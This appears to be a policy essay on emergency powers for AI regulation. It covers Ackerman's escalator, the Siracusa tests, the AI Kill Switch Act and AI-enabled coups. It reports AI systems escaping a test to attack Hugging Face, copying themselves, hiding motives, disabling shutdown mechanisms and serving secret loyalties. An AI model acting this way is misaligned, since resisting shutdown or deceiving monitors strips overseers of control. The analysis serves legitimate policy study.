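The political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted something stronger than deference. In 1948 Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, examined how the United States, Britain, France and Germany had governed in crises. He concluded that no government could survive if it ruled out dictatorship when the nation's life was at stake. He meant a temporary concentration of power to save the constitution, and he set eleven conditions for it. The most important are these:

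- It must be indispensable for preserving the state.
- The person who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends.
- The government must provide for its end at the start.
- Officials must not change more of the ordinary procedure than they have to, or change anything permanently.
- Officials must answer for everything they did.

The Roman Republic came close to this model. At the Senate's request, one of Rome's two consuls, or chief executives, appointed a dictator for at most six months. The consul could not appoint himself. Ackerman reports that Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years and that none stayed past the limit.

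Germany is the usual counterexample. In July 1930 its parliament, the Reichstag, rejected the government's finance bill, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted the measures by emergency decree. When the Reichstag annulled the decree, he dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. Rossiter could correctly reply that this broke his conditions, because the same man declared the emergency and removed the body that could end it, but the conditions protect nobody unless someone other than the ruler can enforce them. William Quirk, who wrote the introduction to a later edition, adds that Rossiter assumed a quick return to normal government, which the war on terrorism did not offer.

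Ackerman's solution is to make emergency powers expire unless a growing share of legislators votes to keep them. He calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". The table applies it to Congress, assuming every member votes.

| Stage | Approval needed | Senators (of 100) | Representatives (of 435) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if Congress is away | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 51 | 218 |
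| Next two months | 60 per cent | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 70 | 305 |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent | 80 | 348 |

After about seven months, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee it, with immediate access to all the executive's documents, so that legislators would know what they were voting to renew.

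Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complain that Ackerman leaves unclear what a declaration of emergency would allow officials to do, so somebody would have to improvise. Ackerman's defence is that frightened politicians will grant extraordinary powers anyway, and that without a framework those powers may have no end date. The complaint is fair for terrorism, where the powers might include mass detention. It would matter less for AI if the statute allowed officials only to stop a particular model.

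In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, denies that speed and deliberation conflict. She argues that people act fast when they have done their thinking beforehand. Someone trained in CPR can start at once because others have already worked out what to do and taught it. Even if Posner is right that nobody can rehearse for a danger nobody has imagined, a legislature can still decide in advance who may act, for how long, and who will check. Officials are badly placed to answer these questions about themselves during a crisis.

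### The tests in international law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, turns some of these ideas into law. The United States has ratified it, but China has only signed it. Article 4 lets a government suspend some of the treaty's rights in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency, tell the other parties to the treaty, and go no further than the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture.

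In 1984 a group of legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, and wrote principles for interpreting the treaty's limits. The Siracusa Principles are not binding, but they make the tests more exact:

- The threat must be grave and actual or imminent. It must affect the whole population and endanger people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. Fear of a potential danger is not enough, and neither are economic difficulties alone.
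- The measure must be necessary, which it is not if ordinary legal powers would do.
- Its severity, geographical reach and length must be in proportion to the danger.
- It must end as soon as possible, and the legislature must review the need for it promptly and regularly.

These tests govern the suspension of human rights, such as the right to a trial. Most of the bypasses proposed for AI, like a president overriding Colorado's rules on hiring software, would not suspend any human rights. The tests are still a fair standard for the argument from urgency, because they describe what a government should have to show before it sets aside the ordinary limits on its power.

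### A race as an emergency

An AI race, as usually described, fails the first test. Amodei fears that China could dominate democracies militarily, which would be grave. But Chinese models are still months behind, so this danger is expected rather than present. Much of the rest of the case for speed concerns investment and market share, and under the Siracusa Principles, economic trouble alone does not justify emergency powers.

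It is no easier to show that exceptional powers are necessary, since Congress was able to displace the state laws and refused. Showing that they are proportionate requires an estimate of how much delay a suspended law was causing, and advocates of speed rarely give one.

The hardest test for a claimed emergency is whether it has a clear end. Ackerman noted that a war between states ends with a visible surrender, armistice or treaty, but a war on terrorism does not. An AI race also lacks a clear end. Officials can claim emergency powers to protect the United States' lead or to help it catch up, so its position in the race never establishes when they should give the powers back.

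When a president says that the country is in a race with its adversaries, and then orders agencies to act against state laws on that ground, the same person declares the race and gains power from declaring it. The Roman Republic usually separated these roles by having a consul name someone else as dictator.

Advocates of speed have one good reply, which is that a government that waited for actual harm would act too late if AI systems that improve their successors could turn a lead of months into permanent dominance. The Siracusa Principles allow for this by accepting imminent danger as grounds for emergency powers. An official who invoked imminent danger would need evidence of a particular development, such as a foreign project about to produce such a system, and could justify only measures directed at that development. Congress would usually have time to vote on those measures, as it did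 on the 2008 bank rescue.

### An AI system that is already doing harm

The case for exceptional powers is much stronger when an AI system is already causing serious harm. Suppose one is spreading through hospital networks and locking patients' records. If its developer cannot or will not stop it, waiting even a few days for a court order could kill patients. Officials can match their response to the danger by blocking one account, disabling one ability or shutting down the whole system, and the emergency ends when the system is under control.

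A shutdown like this doesn't require a threat to the life of the nation, because stopping a product does not suspend anyone's basic rights. Governments already order such shutdowns under ordinary statutes. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, and kept the order in place until November 2020. Regulators in China and Europe acted before the agency did, although it already had the power to ground the aircraft.

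Slow detection may be a bigger problem than a lack of legal authority. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Until then, no official could have known which system to shut down. Legislators do not need emergency powers to require developers to keep records and report incidents.

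The power to stop one dangerous system does not include other powers. Locke's ruler could pull down a house in the path of a fire, but the fire was no reason for him to rewrite the building code on his own.

### How long emergency powers last

Critics of judicial deference say that judges overlook two harms of emergency action: lasting damage to institutions and bad policy made in fear. *Accommodating Emergencies* treats both as open to doubt. American experience offers some evidence on the first.

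In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, including one that President Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely renew most of them, and more than 40 were in force at the start of 2025. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter acted against Iran during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it.

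One of these emergencies concerns technology. President George W. Bush declared it in August 2001 because the law authorizing American export controls was about to expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but presidents kept renewing the emergency.

The danger is somewhat smaller than the ages of these emergencies suggest. Most are the basis for financial sanctions, which by law require a declared emergency, and many of those sanctions have broad support in Congress. Still, they show that an annual deadline achieves little if the person who holds the power can extend it alone.

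The Act has also failed when Congress objected. On 15 February 2019, just after Congress gave him much less money for a border wall than he wanted, Trump declared an emergency over what he called a border security and humanitarian crisis (Weitzman 2021). "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, "but I'd rather do it much faster." Both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The original Act gave the president no veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling led Congress to accept one. Under Ackerman's escalator, the president would instead need votes in Congress to continue the emergency.

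Emergency powers can spread to new targets too. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. Within weeks, the police used it to place climate activists under house arrest during a UN conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times before it ended two years later, and a new law made versions of several of its powers permanent.

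In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether such powers save lives by comparing deaths from natural disasters across countries whose constitutions give the executive different emergency powers. After adjusting for the severity of the disasters, they found more deaths where the constitution gave the executive more power, which they had not expected. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

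The finding is a correlation, and countries with weak institutions may both write strong emergency powers into their constitutions and handle floods badly. Earthquakes also differ from AI systems, which a developer may be able to switch off. Presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, so the study does not show that a strong executive is always a disadvantage. But the case for deference assumes that more executive power means a better response, and the study does not support that assumption.

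### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would define an emergency power over AI in advance. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

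These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of economic damage.
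- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

The FRONTIER Act contains a rival version of the power, and the two bills have almost opposite strengths.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | After an incident has occurred | When a catastrophic risk is imminent |
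| Harm required | None for three of the four kinds of incident | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage |
| Time limit on an order | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time with new findings |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Rapid hearing, then court |

The Kill Switch Act does well on proportion. An order must match the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also report each order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June had no published criteria.

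The bill does worse on the other Siracusa tests. A chatbot that pursued a harmless but unintended goal could count as a loss of control, so the threat need not be grave. Yet officials could not act against a system that was about to kill people for the first time unless it had already done something else on the bill's list. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill's text. An order could also last indefinitely. A company's petition would not suspend it, and would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

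The bill also excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing", where developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. This exclusion is sensible, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI's agents then escaped. A company could dispute whether the exclusion covers such an attack while the Secretary is deciding whether to act.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that attack, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes better objections in the same article. He doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. The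 second objection applies to any minimum standard. He also assumes that companies would otherwise compete on safety, which is doubtful when customers cannot see how good a shutdown mechanism is.

A shutdown mechanism may also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that AI models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down but does not expressly require them to rehearse a shutdown, so a company might discover a fault only when it received an order. Scarry's argument supports adding regular drills. If others had already copied a model's weights, an order to one company would not recall those copies.

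The bill's sponsors could easily correct most of these faults by borrowing the FRONTIER Act's time limits and its trigger for imminent danger, and by requiring serious harm, or a real prospect of it, before a full shutdown. They will probably have the chance, because the bill, like the FRONTIER Act, must be reintroduced in January unless Congress passes it first.

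## What is lost when legislatures and courts are bypassed

The fifth premise of the argument for a bypass is that the gains exceed the losses. Critics describe four losses: outsiders catch fewer mistakes, people have less reason to obey, courts cannot protect those an official wants to punish, and a small group may find it easier to keep power permanently. Anyone can look for faults in the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, because a bill becomes public before Congress votes on it, but an executive that acts alone can skip this step.

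### Mistakes that insiders miss

The argument from error correction assumes that people who write a rule will probably make mistakes. Outsiders will notice some that the writers missed, because they know different things or stand to lose from the rule. Open procedures let them see the text in time to object and require someone to respond.

Outsiders can help find flaws even if they are less expert than officials. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five officials has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If everyone reads independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Adding twenty outsiders, each with only a 5 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, lowers the chance that everyone misses it to 0.8⁵ × 0.95²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Five real officials would probably all miss it more than 33 per cent of the time, since people with the same training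 and boss tend to overlook the same things.

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework that would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The test would therefore bind developers only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up with them. Because the proposal was open to this scrutiny, legislators can close that gap before anything becomes law.

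Outsiders cannot check the administration's secret review framework as they can the published order. The Federation of American Scientists noticed from the order alone that the NSA director both sets the threshold for review and makes the final decision on which models meet it, so if the threshold is poor, the official best placed to find out is the one who chose it.

As the Cato Institute argues, the risk of helping attackers justifies hiding some details of the tests but not the criteria. A more awkward objection to open procedure is that the outsiders who take part are seldom typical of the public. A 2006 study of 40 American agency rules by Jason and Susan Yackee found that agencies changed their drafts to suit comments from businesses but not from other groups. Open procedure may therefore correct the mistakes that hurt companies and leave the rest. But companies take part in closed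 processes too. Trump consulted technology leaders before he issued his June order, while other people had no draft to comment on.

### Whether people obey rules they had no say in

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and that legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be punished. They judged legitimacy largely by whether the police and courts had treated them fairly, which included letting them tell their side.

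A 2010 experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman is closer to an AI race. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to change the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperative partner no longer earned more than cooperating. A computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself. Participants cooperated more under the new payoffs if a vote had introduced them than if the computer had, even among people who had voted the same way. Players may also learn from a vote that the others want to cooperate, which states and companies need to know in a trust dilemma.

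Other experiments suggest that procedure matters less. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended far more on whether they liked the result than on how the authorities had reached it. A rule on frontier models also binds a few companies rather than millions of people, and those companies may comply because they fear fines, whatever they think of the process.

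For these reasons the argument about obedience is fairly weak for frontier AI. It is stronger where inspectors cannot easily see what a company does, because compliance then depends on engineers believing in the rule. Private rules also start with little public trust. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43 per cent thought regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

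Some philosophers would object to a bypass even if everyone obeyed. Thomas Christiano argues that people who must live under the same laws will disagree about them, and that they are publicly treated as equals only if each has an equal say in making them. On this view, a president who imposes a good rule without authority still wrongs the people who had a right to help decide. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about results, but it explains why many people would resent a bypass that worked.

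### Courts and the people an official wants to punish

In 1943 Congress stopped the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversive beliefs. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) that Congress had punished them without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Elections could hardly have protected three individuals from a majority that disliked them, so they needed a judge who did not depend on that majority.

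Executives can misuse their power in the same way. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations. The public seems to understand that courts can check this kind of retaliation. In Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), 56 per cent of voters saw Trump's removal of CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House press pool as punishment for negative coverage, and 60 per cent wanted the courts to overturn it.

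Judges can also block what a majority wants. xAI has asked courts to suspend laws that elected legislators passed in Colorado, Minnesota and California, and a judge who wrongly agreed would leave the public with less protection than it had voted for. This is a drawback of judicial review, but bypassing the courts would give the decision to the official whose conduct is in question, not to voters. A judge at least has to publish reasons, and a legislature can usually rewrite a statute that a court has misread.

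The protection courts offer is also uneven. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once and had billions of dollars in revenue to defend. A small developer that received the same threat might give in, and a customer who lost access to a model might never learn that an official was responsible. Courts can still help people who never sue, because officials who expect a lawsuit have a reason to check and record their grounds before they act.

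### A small group that no longer needs anyone else

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where their opponents had gathered. The unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, a few leaders could seize power without so many helpers. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

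- Leaders could replace people with an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could train a model to serve him secretly, in a way that its other users would have trouble detecting.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Wiblin (2025) and Davidson discuss three ways such a coup could happen. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt one. Plotters could subvert an existing army or build their own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within, which is the closest of the three to bypassing democratic institutions. Each time such a leader sets aside a legislature or a court, fewer people can stop the next step.

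Much of this depends on systems that do not exist yet. In 2026 developers could not reliably make their own agents stay within their instructions, so a perfectly loyal AI workforce looks some way off. A coup attempt would still be unsafe because, as one commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out, plotters would have to trust AI to seize power while they had few humans to control it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

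Congress can also concentrate power lawfully. A vote to merge the leading American developers into one government project would give a few officials exclusive access to the best models. The argument is therefore an objection to concentrated control in general. It applies to a bypass in particular because officials who take a power for themselves choose their own limits, whereas Congress can attach budgets, inspectors and expiry dates to a power it grants.

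Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several parties. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing increases the risk that someone steals or misuses a model, though a government could limit that risk by giving access only to bodies such as courts and congressional committees. Under rules against misuse, a model might refuse an illegal order, as Alpha's officers did, but on the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 procurement law, a supplier that trains its model to refuse could count as a security risk.

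If the danger is real, even a small probability that a bypass lets a small group ignore elections should count heavily in the cost *C*, which the gain from the bypass has to exceed. Voters could not correct that mistake, whereas they can replace a president who has made a bad rule, and his successor can revoke it.

### What legislatures get wrong

Supporters of a bypass can fairly object that these arguments assume an ideal legislature. Real ones can be deadlocked, as Congress has often been over AI, or captured by the industries they regulate. *The root cause of the AI crisis is our democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies have lobbied representatives to serve them rather than the public. If that is right, a vote in Congress may reflect the public's wishes little better than a decree would.

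Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, concede that public bodies can be corrupted but argue that voters at least have some control over them. Voters also elect the president, so this argument works better against rule by companies than against rule by presidential decree. A better argument against decrees is that lobbyists need to win over only one office instead of two chambers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, takes a sensible middle position. It wants the laboratories' expertise to inform federal rules but does not want those who might gain from weak oversight to write them.

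Majorities can also choose badly even when they follow every procedure. In 1882 Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred Chinese labourers from entering the country and Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens. President Chester Arthur signed it, and the Supreme Court upheld a stricter version in 1889. Despite open debate, Congress did not repeal the exclusion laws until 1943, partly because most of the people they hurt could not vote.

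An American AI model could cause a disaster that killed people in Kenya or harmed people not yet born. None of them can vote for Congress, but they cannot vote for a president or Anthropic's board either. An executive who cares about them might protect them better than a selfish majority would, but they cannot contradict him if he only claims to act for them. Legislatures can lawfully do something about this. In 2015 the Welsh parliament created a commissioner to look after the interests of future generations. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them.

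### What polls show about speed and safety

Most Americans prefer AI safety rules to faster development when pollsters ask them to choose. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports this result from a Gallup survey, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) dates to September 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) report similar answers to questions that mention China. The table also includes *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), which covers compulsory testing, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026).

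| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News (Balara) | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
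| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% to 22% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

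The wording of the questions affects the size of these majorities. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy would also have chosen the rules. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It drew its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, so its sample is less reliable than AP-NORC's random one. Still, five pollsters using different questions and samples all found more support for caution than for speed.

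Advocates of speed can find some support in the same surveys. In Gallup's, 79 per cent considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But Americans seem to rank safety higher. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same of competing with China.

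Polling does not authorise a bypass in either direction. Respondents choose between statements they cannot amend, whereas legislators must decide who has to do what, by when and under what penalty. Many respondents have also given the subject little thought. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 54 per cent said they did not know enough to say. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) partly addresses this problem by briefing respondents on the benefits and risks before asking their views, but even well-informed respondents have no authority to make law.

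People can also want a policy without agreeing that a particular person may impose it. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent thought the technology industry should regulate AI, 26 per cent chose the states, 24 per cent chose Congress and 11 per cent chose the president. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 per cent would have barred states from regulating AI, while half would have let them do so until Congress passed federal rules. Majority support would not have made Truman's seizure of the steel mills lawful. An election confers authority, but the Democrats who won in November 2026 still have to pass a bill.

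### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that bypassing legislatures and courts would raise a country's chance of winning the race by 5 percentage points, and that winning is worth 100 units more than losing. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. Suppose the bypass would also raise the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and that a disaster would do 300 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.02 × 300, or 6 units. The net result is an expected loss of 1 unit, before counting any loss of accountability.

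If a disaster would do only 200 units of harm, the expected loss is 4 and the bypass has a net gain of 1. Above 250 units it becomes a net loss, and nobody can measure the harm of an unprecedented disaster that exactly. The probabilities are no easier to estimate. With 300 units at stake, the bypass breaks even if it raises the chance of disaster by 1.67 percentage points instead of 2. By comparison, when Saeri and colleagues asked specialists how likely a race was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, the confidence interval around their average answer was almost ten points wide.

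Whoever makes the estimates therefore largely makes the decision. An official can get the answer he wants without lying. He may expect credit for winning and give less weight to harm that would fall on foreigners or later governments. If he counts only 60 per cent of a 300-unit disaster, he calculates an expected loss of 3.6 units and a net gain of 1.4.

Honest mistakes cause trouble too, especially if several people can act alone, because the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five people independently estimate the value of a policy, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 units. Each approves the policy if their estimate is above zero.

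| Whose approval the policy needs | Chance it goes ahead if it really loses 1 unit | Chance it goes ahead if it really gains 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 31% | 69% |
| Any one of the five | 84% | Over 99% |
| A majority of the five | 17% | 83% |
| All five | 0.3% | 16% |

In the table, a majority vote stops more bad policies and passes more good ones than one person's judgement does. But if everyone has a veto, most good policies fail, which is the complaint people make about Congress. The table therefore supports voting more clearly than it supports every obstacle in American law-making. Its results also depend on the five people making independent errors. If they all relied on the same secret briefing, a vote would add little, so they need access to the underlying figures and to people who dispute them.

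If the bypass gains 1 unit but the loss of accountability does more than 1 unit of harm, the result is a net loss. Advocates of early standards can make the same calculation for a rule that lowers both the chance of winning and the chance of disaster. Suppose winning is worth 100 units and a president's unauthorised safety rule lowers the chance of winning by 5 points. If the rule also lowers the chance of a 300-unit disaster by 2 points, it gains 1 unit before subtracting any loss of accountability. If it lowers the chance of disaster by only 1.5 points, it loses half a unit. Independent testers might notice that the president had overestimated the rule's effect, but only if he had published his estimate.
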